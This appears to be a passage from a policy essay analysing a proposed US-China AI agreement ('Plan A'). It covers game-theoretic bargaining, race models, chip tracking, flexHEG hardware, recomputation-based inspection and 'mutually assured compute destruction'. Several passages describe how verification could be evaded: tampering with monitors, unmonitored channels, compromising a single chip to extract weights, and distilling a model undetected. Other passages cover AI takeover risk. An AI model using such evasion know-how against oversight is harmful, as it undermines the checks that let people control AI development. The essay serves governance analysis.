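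Judging by these figures, Washington seems to have its priorities backwards. According to Alexander, one proposed sale of advanced chips would have cut the American compute advantage from between 10 and 30 times to about twice. That would have reduced the lead much more than handing over a single model. Yet the administration has licensed some chip sales to China while treating a transfer of models as unthinkable.

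Security officials' strongest argument is the possibility of a fast takeoff, the runaway automation of AI research that Plan A is meant to prevent. Anthropic already expects models to help build the next generation, which would turn an advantage in compute into better algorithms and then a lasting lead. In a takeoff, a three-month head start might grow into a gap the follower could never close, because the AI Futures Project estimates that it would take only two months to get from expert-level AI to superintelligence. Alexander, who generally plays down small changes in the lead, agrees that a lead of one or two years would matter a great deal if American models crossed that threshold first.

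If a fast takeoff is coming, the United States should be very reluctant to give China a frontier model shortly before it. But the US lead would also offer little protection, because a country that paused for two months to make its systems safe could lose everything it was trying to protect. An official who expects a fast takeoff therefore has good reason to refuse a transfer, and equally good reason to want an enforceable limit on the race. One who expects slow progress could share more safely, but would see less need to offer China concessions for a deal.

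## Is there a bargain that both Washington and Beijing would accept?

Friedman's main objection to Plan A is that Washington is least willing to make the concessions most likely to attract China. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would also fail, because Beijing would see it as containment.

Even if Friedman is right about Plan A, some other division of the gains might suit both countries. A simple calculation shows what that would depend on.

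### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody can measure the real ones. Suppose leading in AI is worth 100 points to either country and trailing is worth 20, while a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. If they race, the United States wins with probability 0.7, and the race ends in catastrophe with probability 0.2. A deal lowers the risk of catastrophe to 0.05 and gives the two countries 120 points to divide, the same total that a leader and a follower would have. A country's share represents everything in the deal that affects its position, such as how capable its models are allowed to be and whose methods it receives.

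Racing is worth 0.8 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20), or 60.8 points, to the United States. The same calculation for China, with the chances of winning reversed, gives 35.2. Since a deal also ends in catastrophe 5% of the time, the smallest share each country should accept is its figure divided by 0.95, which is 64 points for the United States and 37 for China. Together they need 101 of the 120 points, so any deal that gave the United States between 64 and 83 would leave both better off than racing.

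Washington would refuse an equal split, even though racing makes a catastrophe four times as likely. Its share of 60 would be worth 57 points after allowing for the risk that remains under a deal, while it expects 60.8 points from racing.

| Assumptions | US needs at least | China needs at least | Points to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 64 | 37 | 19 |
| Racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe | 60 | 35 | 25 |
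| Each country has an even chance of winning | 50.5 | 50.5 | 19 |
| The US expects to win with probability 0.9; China still expects 0.3 for itself | 77.5 | 37 | 5.5 |
| Racing is no riskier than a deal | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| Racing is no riskier, and the US expects 0.9 while China expects 0.3 | 92 | 44 | None; 16 short |

Whether both countries would accept a bargain depends largely on what American officials believe about the race. They would accept parity if they put the risk of catastrophe at 25% or more, or their own chance of winning at 64% or less. An official who agreed with Kokotajlo that AI systems would more likely than not turn on their makers would settle for about 40 points. One who thought racing was no riskier than a deal would insist on 76 points, and only one split would then satisfy both countries.

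If that official was also more confident of winning than China thought reasonable, no split would satisfy both. Their disagreement about the odds, more than American strength, would prevent a deal. If China accepted that it had only a 10% chance of winning, it would settle for 28 points, and the two demands would again total exactly 120.

Beijing might also refuse shares that it should accept according to the calculation. Mowshowitz reports the commentator Yishan's view that China might accept equality in AI but would reject any deal that enshrined American superiority. China's minimum would then be 60, and the two minimums would add up to 124. Mowshowitz thinks that if Yishan is right, there is probably no zone of possible agreement, meaning no terms that both sides prefer to no deal. Even a very wise and cooperative American government would need a lot else in return for parity.

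In the example, though, parity leaves the United States only about four points short. China could make up the difference with something outside AI, such as secure supplies of rare earths, and still be far better off than in a race. The real shortfall could be much larger. But the two governments already discuss AI and trade in the same forum, so they could at least try to exchange concessions in one for concessions in the other.

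Friedman points out that other countries in the chip supply chain would also bargain over access, exemptions and security guarantees. Whatever they got would have to come out of the 19 points to spare.

### Terms that might not last

In the example, the two countries sign a deal once and then keep it. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why states often cannot do this. Two states may both prefer a settlement to a fight and still fail to reach one, because neither can bind itself to honour the terms after its power has grown. Robert Powell later argued that this commitment problem causes many wars, and that large, rapid shifts in power make it especially severe.

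A transfer of AI methods could cause such a shift. Suppose the two countries agree on 70 points for the United States and 50 for China, which is more than either would expect from racing. The United States publishes its methods, China catches up, and each now has an even chance of winning if the race resumes. China would then need at least 50.5 points to stay in the deal, so it could demand better terms, and Washington could not take the methods back.

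American negotiators would anticipate this. Once China had caught up, it would honour a deal only if the American share was 69.5 points or less, and the United States would not have signed for less than 64. The range of workable deals would therefore shrink from 19 points to 5.5. If the transfer raised China's chance of winning above about 58%, no deal would be acceptable to both countries both before and after it.

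The risk of a breakdown makes this worse. Friedman reports that Plan A's own analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. Suppose the deal in the example has a 48% chance of collapsing outright, just after China has caught up. The United States would then need a share of at least 76 points to make signing worthwhile, which is more than China would honour. The two countries would therefore not reach a deal, although both would have gained from one that lasted.

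A transfer made later or in small parts would reduce this problem. But it would also give China less reason to join at the start, when Washington would be asking it to stop training and open its data centres.

### What the race models find

The commitment problem can also arise when the leader transfers too little. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a leader that offers a laggard something in return for staying out of a race. In the model, research randomly adds to each state's knowledge, sometimes causes an accident that hurts both, and may at any step produce transformative AI, which ends the race.

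If the leader simply pays the laggard to stop while it keeps advancing itself, the laggard poses less and less of a threat, and eventually the leader has no reason to go on paying. The laggard can foresee this and would rather resume racing while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee that in turn, so under some conditions the deal fails before it starts.

Stafford and Trager find that sharing knowledge can avoid this. In their arrangement, the leader passes on one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same and the laggard could always return to the race. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. In some cases only payments work. Still, the result is awkward for Washington because hosted access, which it can most easily withdraw, presumably has the same weakness as payments, since the recipient learns little and falls further behind.

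Whether both sides accept the deal also depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one of the paper's calculations, they both accept when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather race. With a gap of three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing because it no longer fears losing. When losing the race was made less harmful, the leader would not share at any gap. The paper sees the same pattern in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the nuclear powers offered civilian technology partly because several other states were close to being able to build a bomb.

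This is encouraging for a deal with China, which is close enough behind the United States to worry Americans. But the laggard in the model accepts that the leader will reach transformative AI first. Most countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted a similarly inferior position. China's State Council, by contrast, announced in 2017 that the country aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030.

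Researchers have also modelled whether a closer race is more dangerous when there is no deal. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates an influential 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which each competitor has a level of capability and chooses how careful to be. A competitor's score is its capability minus its safety precautions. The highest score wins, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

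Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise this model to two states and allow for luck. They measure enmity as the share of the prize that a state loses if its rival wins safely. When luck plays no part and both states know each other's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to one. With an enmity of 0.9, a leader that is 0.45 ahead takes half of all possible precautions, and half of its victories end in disaster. With a lead of 0.09, nine in ten do. On these assumptions, sharing methods with a rival and then continuing to race would be extremely dangerous.

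The danger falls when winning depends more on luck, because cutting corners then improves a side's chances less. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that revealing each side's capability has mixed effects. Rivals compete less if they learn they are far apart, but may abandon caution if they learn they are close. On average, openness makes the race safer unless a small advantage is nearly decisive. With the values they plot, openness becomes riskier than secrecy at roughly the point where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

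They use the missile race of the 1950s to show the harm ignorance can do. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping that the Americans would give up. Instead, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that Americans who think a slower pace would hand China victory are similarly misjudging its capabilities. In the worked example, overrating China would make Washington more willing to accept parity. In practice it may have the opposite effect, since the people who most fear a rival are often the least willing to trust it.

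*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a different result on closing the gap between the leader and the laggard. In its model, states learn over time how to use a technology safely, and each can wait or deploy a risky version early. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits, and helping it catch up raises the risk of disaster. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys a risky version to try to win, and helping it catch up lowers the risk. The United States and China look more like this second case. But the model includes only a few levels of knowledge, and the paper focuses on the least dangerous way the race could go.

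Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology somewhat safer can increase the total risk, because states that had held back then use it. In one example with low enmity, every state deploys the most powerful version available once its risk of disaster falls below about 17%, while at slightly higher risks at least one state holds back. They expect this problem to be smaller between bitter rivals, who need less encouragement to take risks. That strengthens the case for sharing safety methods with China.

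None of these results shows what would happen if Washington shared its methods under an agreed ceiling, because the states in the models are still free to race. Adopting Plan A's sharing without a ceiling is riskier than adopting it with one.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether competitors might slow down without a treaty. They model two companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. When the risk of disaster is low, both companies race. When it is high, the leader stops once it is a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle, and waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do, so talks between governments could matter a great deal. Restraint is harder when companies can hide their progress,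 because one can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is more pessimistic. In this 2025 model, the winner gains a sizeable advantage, and the fear of coming second removes the usual benefit of waiting, so the players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. An American or Chinese leader who saw the race this way would not slow down alone, but would still have reason to want an enforceable deal.

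### What does Beijing want?

In the models, both countries want the same prize. But Chinese official statements suggest that Beijing values independence as well as capability. In October 2023 China published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold others back. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should be self-reliant in AI and build hardware and software under its own control.

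Friedman thinks the Communist Party considers self-reliance essential to its own security, economic growth and military modernisation. He criticises Plan A for suggesting that Chinese leaders will want the deal once they understand superintelligence. They might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI they control to stronger AI from an international consortium. Total research transparency would be particularly hard for them to accept, because it could expose military work and limit the Party's discretion. An agreed ceiling on both countries' AI might be easier.

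Suspicion of American motives also predates AI. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion article published around the May summit, recounts a conversation in Beijing in which an American mentioned the nuclear coordination between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark is thin evidence of policy, but it does show that a precedent Americans find reassuring can sound like a warning in Beijing.

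Chips that China must keep buying from America are therefore worth less to Beijing than their performance suggests. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) even claimed that China did not want the chips Washington had just offered. Poor sales since then are consistent with this claim, although Chinese companies and their government may want different things. Companies would like faster chips now, while the government also wants customers for Huawei.

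China also gains influence by giving models away. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares this to Huawei's earlier success in telecommunications: Chinese companies give away the weights, sell products and services around them, and end up with customers who depend on them. Plan A would ban advanced open-weight models, which would remove this source of influence. Replying to a critic, an author from the AI Futures Project said that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban, though terrorists might eventually use such models to engineer pandemics. Negotiators could therefore offer to drop the ban as a concession to Beijing, but doing so would make the deal considerably less safe.

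Beijing still recognizes the dangers. Xi made a public and specific appeal in Shenzhen to keep AI under human control. *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig, 2026) presents recent Chinese policy documents with a commentary by ChatGPT, according to which a May 2026 text on AI agents names "loss of control during operation" as a danger. An AI-written commentary is weak support, but the concern is unsurprising in a government that values control so highly. A deal might appeal to Beijing most if it required Chinese companies to do what the Party already wanted.

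Beijing may still think a deal unnecessary. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a critic of Plan A argues that a rising and confident country is unlikely to conclude within a few years that only an extremely invasive treaty can save it. The United States is ahead in AI models, but China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. Chinese leaders might doubt that a lead of several months would let the Americans dominate them, even if it would.

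Plan A grants most of this. China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, or if it did not realise that falling a few months behind could be fatal. But if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to sign, since the country that is losing ground usually wants a deal more. The worked example supports this, because both countries would accept an equal split if their chances of winning were even. The best time to agree on parity may therefore be when neither country is confident of winning and both still think racing is dangerous.

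### Would pressure help?

Some Americans would rather make it worse for China to refuse a deal than offer it more. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not agree to slow down if that leaves it permanently in second place. It therefore recommends that the United States be ready to threaten "throttling", to give Beijing a reason to accept a deal that binds both countries.

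The worked example suggests that the kind of pressure matters. Suppose tighter chip controls raise the American chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.8. China would then settle for 30 points instead of 37, but the United States would demand 71 instead of 64. The controls would improve the terms for the United States, but a deal would be no more likely because the two sides would have no more room for agreement than before. An equal split would be even less attractive to Washington.

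A threat that makes racing worse for both countries would widen the range of deals they would both accept. If a trade war during the race took five points from each country, the American minimum would fall to 59, and Washington would accept parity. Such a threat is harder to believe, because carrying it out would hurt Americans too. China can also make threats, and it showed in 2025 that it could restrict rare earths.

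The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay by an American analyst who has taken part in AI safety meetings with Chinese officials, warns that pressure could be much worse than ineffective. Efforts to cut off China's supply of chips had already brought retaliation over minerals and obstructed cooperation on safety. If Beijing came to believe that American companies were close to AGI using chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not have. This argument is speculative, but the example leaves out the danger that pressure can change the risk of war as well as the terms of a deal.

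Salib starts from the premise that China will not accept permanent inferiority, which also creates a problem for his conclusion. If he is right, no amount of throttling will make China sign a deal that preserves the American lead. Pressure might persuade Beijing to negotiate, but Washington would still have to offer something close to equality.

### Who would settle the next dispute?

Even a fair division of the gains would need revising as the technology changed. The LessWrong critic argues that Plan A is incomplete because it has no procedure for making such revisions. The plan explains in detail how governments would monitor each other's computing and how each could destroy the other's data centres, but not how they would decide which training methods to ban. In its story, the two presidents bargain and threaten each other.

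An agreement normally narrows what its members can fight over. The World Trade Organization, for instance, has a dispute procedure that is supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. The critic doubts that Washington and Beijing could agree on an equivalent, because with only two members every disagreement would end in a tied vote, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding one. But without a procedure, both would be accepting something like "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

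The Plan A author replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The author thought that publishing research and making both sides' data centres vulnerable would still improve on the present situation, even if governments had to improvise a response to each dispute. This may be true once the plan is working. The critic answered that leaders have to accept it first, and that they would be trading a vague risk from AI for a definite risk from their main rival.

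That risk may have nothing to do with AI safety. If the Chinese economy depended less on advanced chips, Beijing might gain from destroying both countries' data centres. It might also fear that an erratic American president would do so on a whim. Nuclear deterrence also benefits from a fairly clear warning, because radar can detect missiles in flight, but the warning of an AI takeover might be a disputed judgement by a panel of experts. Friedman adds that exposed data centres would tempt each side to strike first in a false alarm, whereas a nuclear force that can survive an attack reduces that temptation.

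These objections are serious, but they apply mainly to the threat of mutual destruction. Governments could agree on a ceiling without that threat, though the punishment for cheating would then be weaker. They could also set a default for deadlocks, such as keeping a disputed method banned until both sides approved it. China might accept that rule more readily if it had already caught up, since otherwise the ban would tend to preserve the American lead.

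Mowshowitz quotes Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, as proposing a way to handle disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Supporters and opponents of a slowdown would agree in advance on events that would make them reconsider, such as unemployment above 25% or an engineered super-pandemic. Each side could accept this because it would expect events to prove it right. Two governments could use a similar clause, with dangerous test results as earlier triggers. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour it, since people have repeatedly ignored events they once regarded as obvious warnings.

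Friedman would start with much smaller exchanges than Plan A's: notices of large training runs, common tests for a few catastrophic abilities, and limited access to declared civilian data centres. In return, Washington could offer conditional relief from its export controls. He also wants withdrawal periods and outside arbitration, so that a dispute over one promise does not end all other cooperation. Small exchanges would not remove the commitment problem, because many small transfers can add up to parity. But each government would lose less if the other stopped cooperating, and Washington could renew a chip licence each year only if China had kept its side of the deal, whereas it could not take back a published training method.

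## Can what is shared be limited, checked or taken back?

Washington would risk less in a deal if it could control a technology after sharing it, or at least quickly detect when the recipient broke its promises. Engineers have proposed ways to do both. A few already work on a commercial scale, while others exist only as designs or small experiments. These methods protect models and chips much better than they protect knowledge.

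### Hosted access

Hosted access is the most mature way to share a model and keep control of it. Logs help the owner notice misuse, though they don't prevent it. Anthropic could study and disclose the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 because the attackers used a model it hosted.

Identity checks are the weak part of controlling access. A determined user can work through a front company, a proxy abroad or thousands of false accounts, and in June 2026 Anthropic had no quick way to sort even its ordinary users by citizenship. A deal between governments would make users easier to check. The recipient could name the agencies and people who needed access, Washington could limit how much each of them used, and distillation attempts would be easier to spot among a few hundred known users than among millions.

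This control reduces the recipient's privacy. A foreign defence ministry that sends its questions to an American data centre reveals its worries to the owner, and possibly to American intelligence. The ministry also has to trust that it is getting the promised model and not a weaker one. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that others could trace them to a specific set of weights. Modern processors and some AI chips also offer confidential computing, which gives a distant user proof that nobody has tampered with the code running on them. A ministry might use such proof to check that its host was not recording its questions, but the host would then lose the logs it relies on to catch abuse.

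### Weights that run only on approved chips

If the recipient wants to keep its queries on its own computers, the owner has to hand over the weights in a form that the recipient can use but not copy. *Part III* of a series commissioned by the British research agency ARIA (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes hardware that might allow this, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A small security processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor can prove to outsiders what the chip has done and enforce rules on its use. The chip disables itself if someone tries to break into the enclosure.

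"Controlled deployment" would use this hardware to lend a model. An American company would encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could unlock them. The British government, for example, would install those chips in its own data centre and load the encrypted file. The security processor would check that approved software was running, unlock the weights inside the enclosure, and release only the answers. British questions would never leave the building, and nobody in Britain would hold a readable copy of the model. The chips could also need a licence that expired unless the Americans renewed it, so Washington could end the loan.

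An attacker could corrupt the factory that makes the security processors, divert finished chips to a secret site, or tamper with them in place. Aarne and Petrie note that evading a limit on training would require compromising many chips, but extracting a model might require compromising only one.

This difference matters for Aarne and Petrie's proposal to test the chips by examining about one finished device in every thousand very thoroughly. Inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one bad device if a saboteur slipped 1,000 into the supply, but only about a 1% chance if the saboteur slipped in ten. Aarne and Petrie would add cameras, resident inspectors from each bloc, and random allocation of chips, so that no buyer could count on receiving the bad ones. Even so, the system would protect a limit on training better than it would protect the weights of a particular model.

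Under controlled deployment, the owner also loses its logs of how the model is used, so the recipient could distil the model (train another model on its answers) without the owner seeing, unless the chips limited how many answers the model could output.

The recipient would worry about hidden weaknesses known only to the Americans. People have long suspected the NSA of planting subtle flaws in two American encryption standards, and the Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's H20. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design the hardware together, justifying every choice to each other. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. They think buyers could tolerate overhead rising from, for example, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

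FlexHEGs are still a proposal. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan supply some of the parts, and Aarne and Petrie expect that engineers could produce a basic version fairly quickly. But they consider most commercial security modules too weak for use between rival states, and physical protection against tampering is a less established science than cryptography. For the next few years, controlled deployment is a more plausible offer to Britain or Japan than to China, because an ally has less reason to attack the chips and more to lose if the United States catches it.

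### Keeping track of chips

Chips are physical objects, so governments can count them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a simple method that could start immediately, in which inspectors visit data centres with the host's permission, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. In a more advanced method, the chip itself proves roughly where it is. For example, it can reply to a signed message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby.

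Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake these answers. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal who is using it over the internet, a gap the November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to close.

A register could record each chip from the factory onwards. In the MIRI paper *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold, because a handful of factories make nearly all high-end chips. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records. A government that expects a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, and one that has put chips in military data centres may refuse to let anyone count them. Each year of untracked sales therefore makes a register less useful. Washington can use a register to detect missing chips and then refuse to sell more, but the missing chips will keep working.

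### Checking a rival's data centres

A deal with China would require checking what happens in the data centres each side has declared and whether either side has any others.

Under Plan A, the two governments look for undeclared data centres mainly by following sales records. In *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), they start with companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $100 million. Within a year, they account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100s. Sales records don't show where about 1% of compute ended up, mostly because of smuggling and scrapped chips. Satellite images of data centres reveal half of that. To find the rest, both governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

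By the end of the year in this story, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander similarly puts the share of existing chips traced at 98.5%. Plan A estimates that a competent Chinese effort started a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's compute without the United States obtaining clear evidence of a violation.

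The plan has China holding about 8% of the world's compute before the deal, so a Chinese project with only 1% of the world's compute would be using an eighth of China's chips. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project calculated that a project using the hidden 1.5% would take more than a decade to produce a runaway improvement in AI. That estimate would be less reassuring if the project could use much better methods than those assumed.

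Checking a declared data centre is a harder engineering problem. Suppose the two countries have paused training but still allow customers to use finished models. Inspectors could attach network taps to the cables to record what goes into and out of each rack of chips. They would then run the declared model again on a few randomly chosen inputs and compare the results with the recorded outputs, a method called recomputation. If the outputs differed, the data centre had been running something else. Inspectors who rechecked one computation in a thousand would have about a 99% chance of catching an operator that had run 5,000 forbidden ones, so they would need far less compute than the data centre itself.

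Limiting the speed of connections between racks would also help, because training normally requires racks to exchange enormous files, whereas answering questions mostly involves text. A full update to a trillion-parameter model is about a terabyte, which would take more than a day to leave a rack at ten megabytes a second. An operator could compress the updates, so the limit would slow training without ruling it out. Inspectors could also have the racks' memory wiped regularly to remove anything a model had learned. In one early test, engineers took about a day to wipe a rack in a way they could prove, and more than 100 terabytes apparently remained.

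An operator could try to defeat these checks by tampering with the monitoring devices or sending information through unmonitored channels. The inspectors' equipment could also be used for spying, since the computer that repeats the work has to handle customers' questions and the owner's methods. Under Plan A, those methods would already be public. If Washington wanted to verify Chinese restraint while keeping American methods secret, the equipment would have to protect far more, so a deal that shares less would be harder to check in this respect. Cryptographic proofs might eventually solve this by showing that a computation was correct without revealing anything else, but in one small experiment a proof took over a million times as long as the original computation.

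### How ready is verification?

Specialists are fairly optimistic about how soon verification could be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, with serious effort, governments could probably verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years, without speculative advances in technology. Alexander says the monitoring equipment that Plan A needs would take one or two years to develop. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for use between rival states, invites corrections from engineers and policy experts.

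Actual progress in late 2026 looks slower. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the startup Lucid Computing, reports the engineering firm Amodo's assessment of the field. The algorithms have advanced significantly, but four other parts of the work are "not on track": securing the computers that repeat the calculations, reporting the results, ensuring network taps are properly installed, and physical security and audits. Nobody has started systematically trying to break a recomputation system.

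Lucid is trying to do some of this testing. It is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each, in a government-funded research institute. The equipment should show where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute's team will try to break it, using a plan that Lucid does not see in advance, and the results will be published even if they are bad. The project has 18 months. Lucid admits that sixteen chips are not a frontier cluster, that nobody has worked out how to extend the system to 100,000, and that it is not building "a treaty-grade verification stack".

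Money and official interest could speed this up. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system on one rack of Nvidia chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the government's AI testing centre and industry to form a consortium to build a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign compute that don't require anyone's permission.

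If the two governments agreed on a deal in early 2027, they could start with declarations, visits and cameras. With these they could check that large data centres were switched off, and perhaps find most of the undeclared ones. But a country that kept using AI at full scale could not prove by these means alone that it was not training anything new.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Detecting a violation does little good if the cheater keeps what it has gained. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States and China to agree to what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction", after the Cold War doctrine that a nuclear attack would also destroy the attacker. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the plan would cover the chips the two countries add after making the deal.

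The scheme would let each country disable the other's chips and destroy its new data centres. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese forces, and China would build its new ones in Canada, within reach of American forces. American chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. If China caught the United States cheating, it would stop the messages and destroy the American data centres. According to Hamamoto, if the deal collapsed, the Americans and Canadians might also try to seize the Chinese data centres, which China would destroy to prevent their capture.

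Mutual destruction of chips is the closest any of the proposals comes to taking a transfer back. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson uses the plan's figures to show how much compute each side would have left. By 2040 the United States would hold 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. Each country would also keep older chips in storage, out of the other's reach, and the American stock would be ten times the size of the Chinese one. If only those stored chips survived, China's compute would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth. The United States would regain its hardware advantage, but China would keep the methods and probably the chip technology it had learned in the meantime.

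On the same figures, Beijing would have a reason not to carry out its threat. If the United States cheated, China could punish it only by making its own position relative to the United States much worse. Davidson argues that fear of retaliation, which keeps a nuclear power from attacking, might in this scheme keep the victim of cheating from enforcing the deal. To stop a quick recovery, the victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, and so most of both countries' physical economies. Nvidia got some controls on its chip sales lifted, and Davidson expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the economy.

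There would also be less time to stop a cheater as compute grows. Under Plan A, the world's compute increases about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster, so it would be 25 times faster in 2033 and roughly 600 times faster in 2040. A process that would have taken a year without the deal would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A cheater might finish before anyone noticed, or copy its weights and methods to a safe place just before the missiles arrived.

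Exposed data centres would give each side less reason to strike first in a false alarm than Friedman suggests. In a nuclear crisis, striking first is tempting if it can destroy the weapons the enemy would use to retaliate. But if China destroyed the American data centres in Mongolia, the United States would still have the missiles aimed at the Chinese data centres in Canada. China would soon lose those data centres and would have gained little by striking first.

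The temptation returns if one side believes it can protect its own data centres. Davidson describes a cheater that is ready to disrupt its rival's forces, fly in troops to defend its own sites, and attack the rival's sites as soon as the rival discovers the violation. He suggests keeping American and Chinese forces away from their own countries' data centres. The risk would also grow if armies depended on AI running in the exposed data centres, because a first strike would then weaken the enemy's ability to respond.

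To prevent hesitation, Davidson raises the possibility of letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make false alarms more dangerous, and a government worried about them would want a delay so that officials could check the evidence. Withholding the "continue" messages would be a sensible first step, since both sides could resume them after a mistake. But a cheater might have secretly disabled the switches, and by the late 2030s a few days' delay could be fatal.

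Davidson leans towards a different plan that would need less of this. Governments would stop adding compute and improve models slowly through better software, so if the deal collapsed, the race that followed would be slower. They could build more data centres later, but few would agree to demolish existing ones. However, better software may be harder to make safe than larger models, and it leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do.

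### The methods cannot be recovered

None of these mechanisms can take back algorithmic insights. An owner can close an account, let a licence lapse or switch off a chip, but Chinese engineers who had learned an American training method would still know it after losing their data centres in Canada. Plan A may make this problem worse, because companies would publish even the methods that regulators had banned. A country that left the deal could immediately start using all the banned methods.

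Barnett's paper, published in August 2026, examines how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. Barnett assumes they would use rules like those in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would limit the size of training runs. The paper lists 15 developments that could make restraint harder or impossible. Governments could reverse four of them, including a country's refusal to accept inspectors. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips that nobody can track. Five would be almost impossible to reverse, including progress in algorithms and the release of a dangerous model.

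Better algorithms weaken every limit based on counting chips. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. The table applies these rates to a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today, assuming training time stays the same.

| Years from now | Chips needed if the requirement falls 3-fold a year | Chips needed if it falls 60-fold a year |
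|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 28 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 1 |
| 5 | 410 | 1 |

In three years, inspectors would still have large data centres to look for at the slower rate, but at the faster rate they would be looking for a few servers after only two. Sharing methods would bring a recipient to that point sooner, but secrecy would not prevent it, because American and Chinese researchers would keep improving their algorithms. Only a limit on research would slow this change. Barnett thinks governments could enforce such a limit partly by interviewing the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier, though this would work much less well once AI systems could do the research.

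A finished model is even harder to contain. It may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the best open models fit in about one terabyte. Even a government that deleted its copy as promised might be unable to prove it. A deal that lent China a model in readable form could require China to return or delete it, but no inspector could confirm that China had complied.

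Barnett warns that nobody may recognise the point after which restraint is no longer possible, and so recommends acting early. That gives even Washington officials who see no need for a slowdown yet a reason to set up registers and inspections soon. It is also a reason to keep the most dangerous models and methods out of any early exchange, since a mistake in sharing chips would be easier to correct than a mistake in sharing those.

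### How would a deal end?

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines several agreements on weapons and the environment, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement on climate change. It finds that these treaties provide for a member leaving, but none states specific conditions under which the whole treaty would end, such as when it has achieved its purpose.

For AI, it recommends a fixed initial period in which a new organisation would work out what conditions must be met before governments could safely raise the limit on training. A fixed period is easy to verify, but if companies expect the agreement to lapse, they will spend the last months preparing to race. Conditions based on safety research would be more accurate but much harder to judge. A council of experts could decide when the conditions had been met, though governments might disagree with it about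 which risks mattered most. Companies would also work hard to satisfy the wording of the conditions, whether or not AI had become safer.

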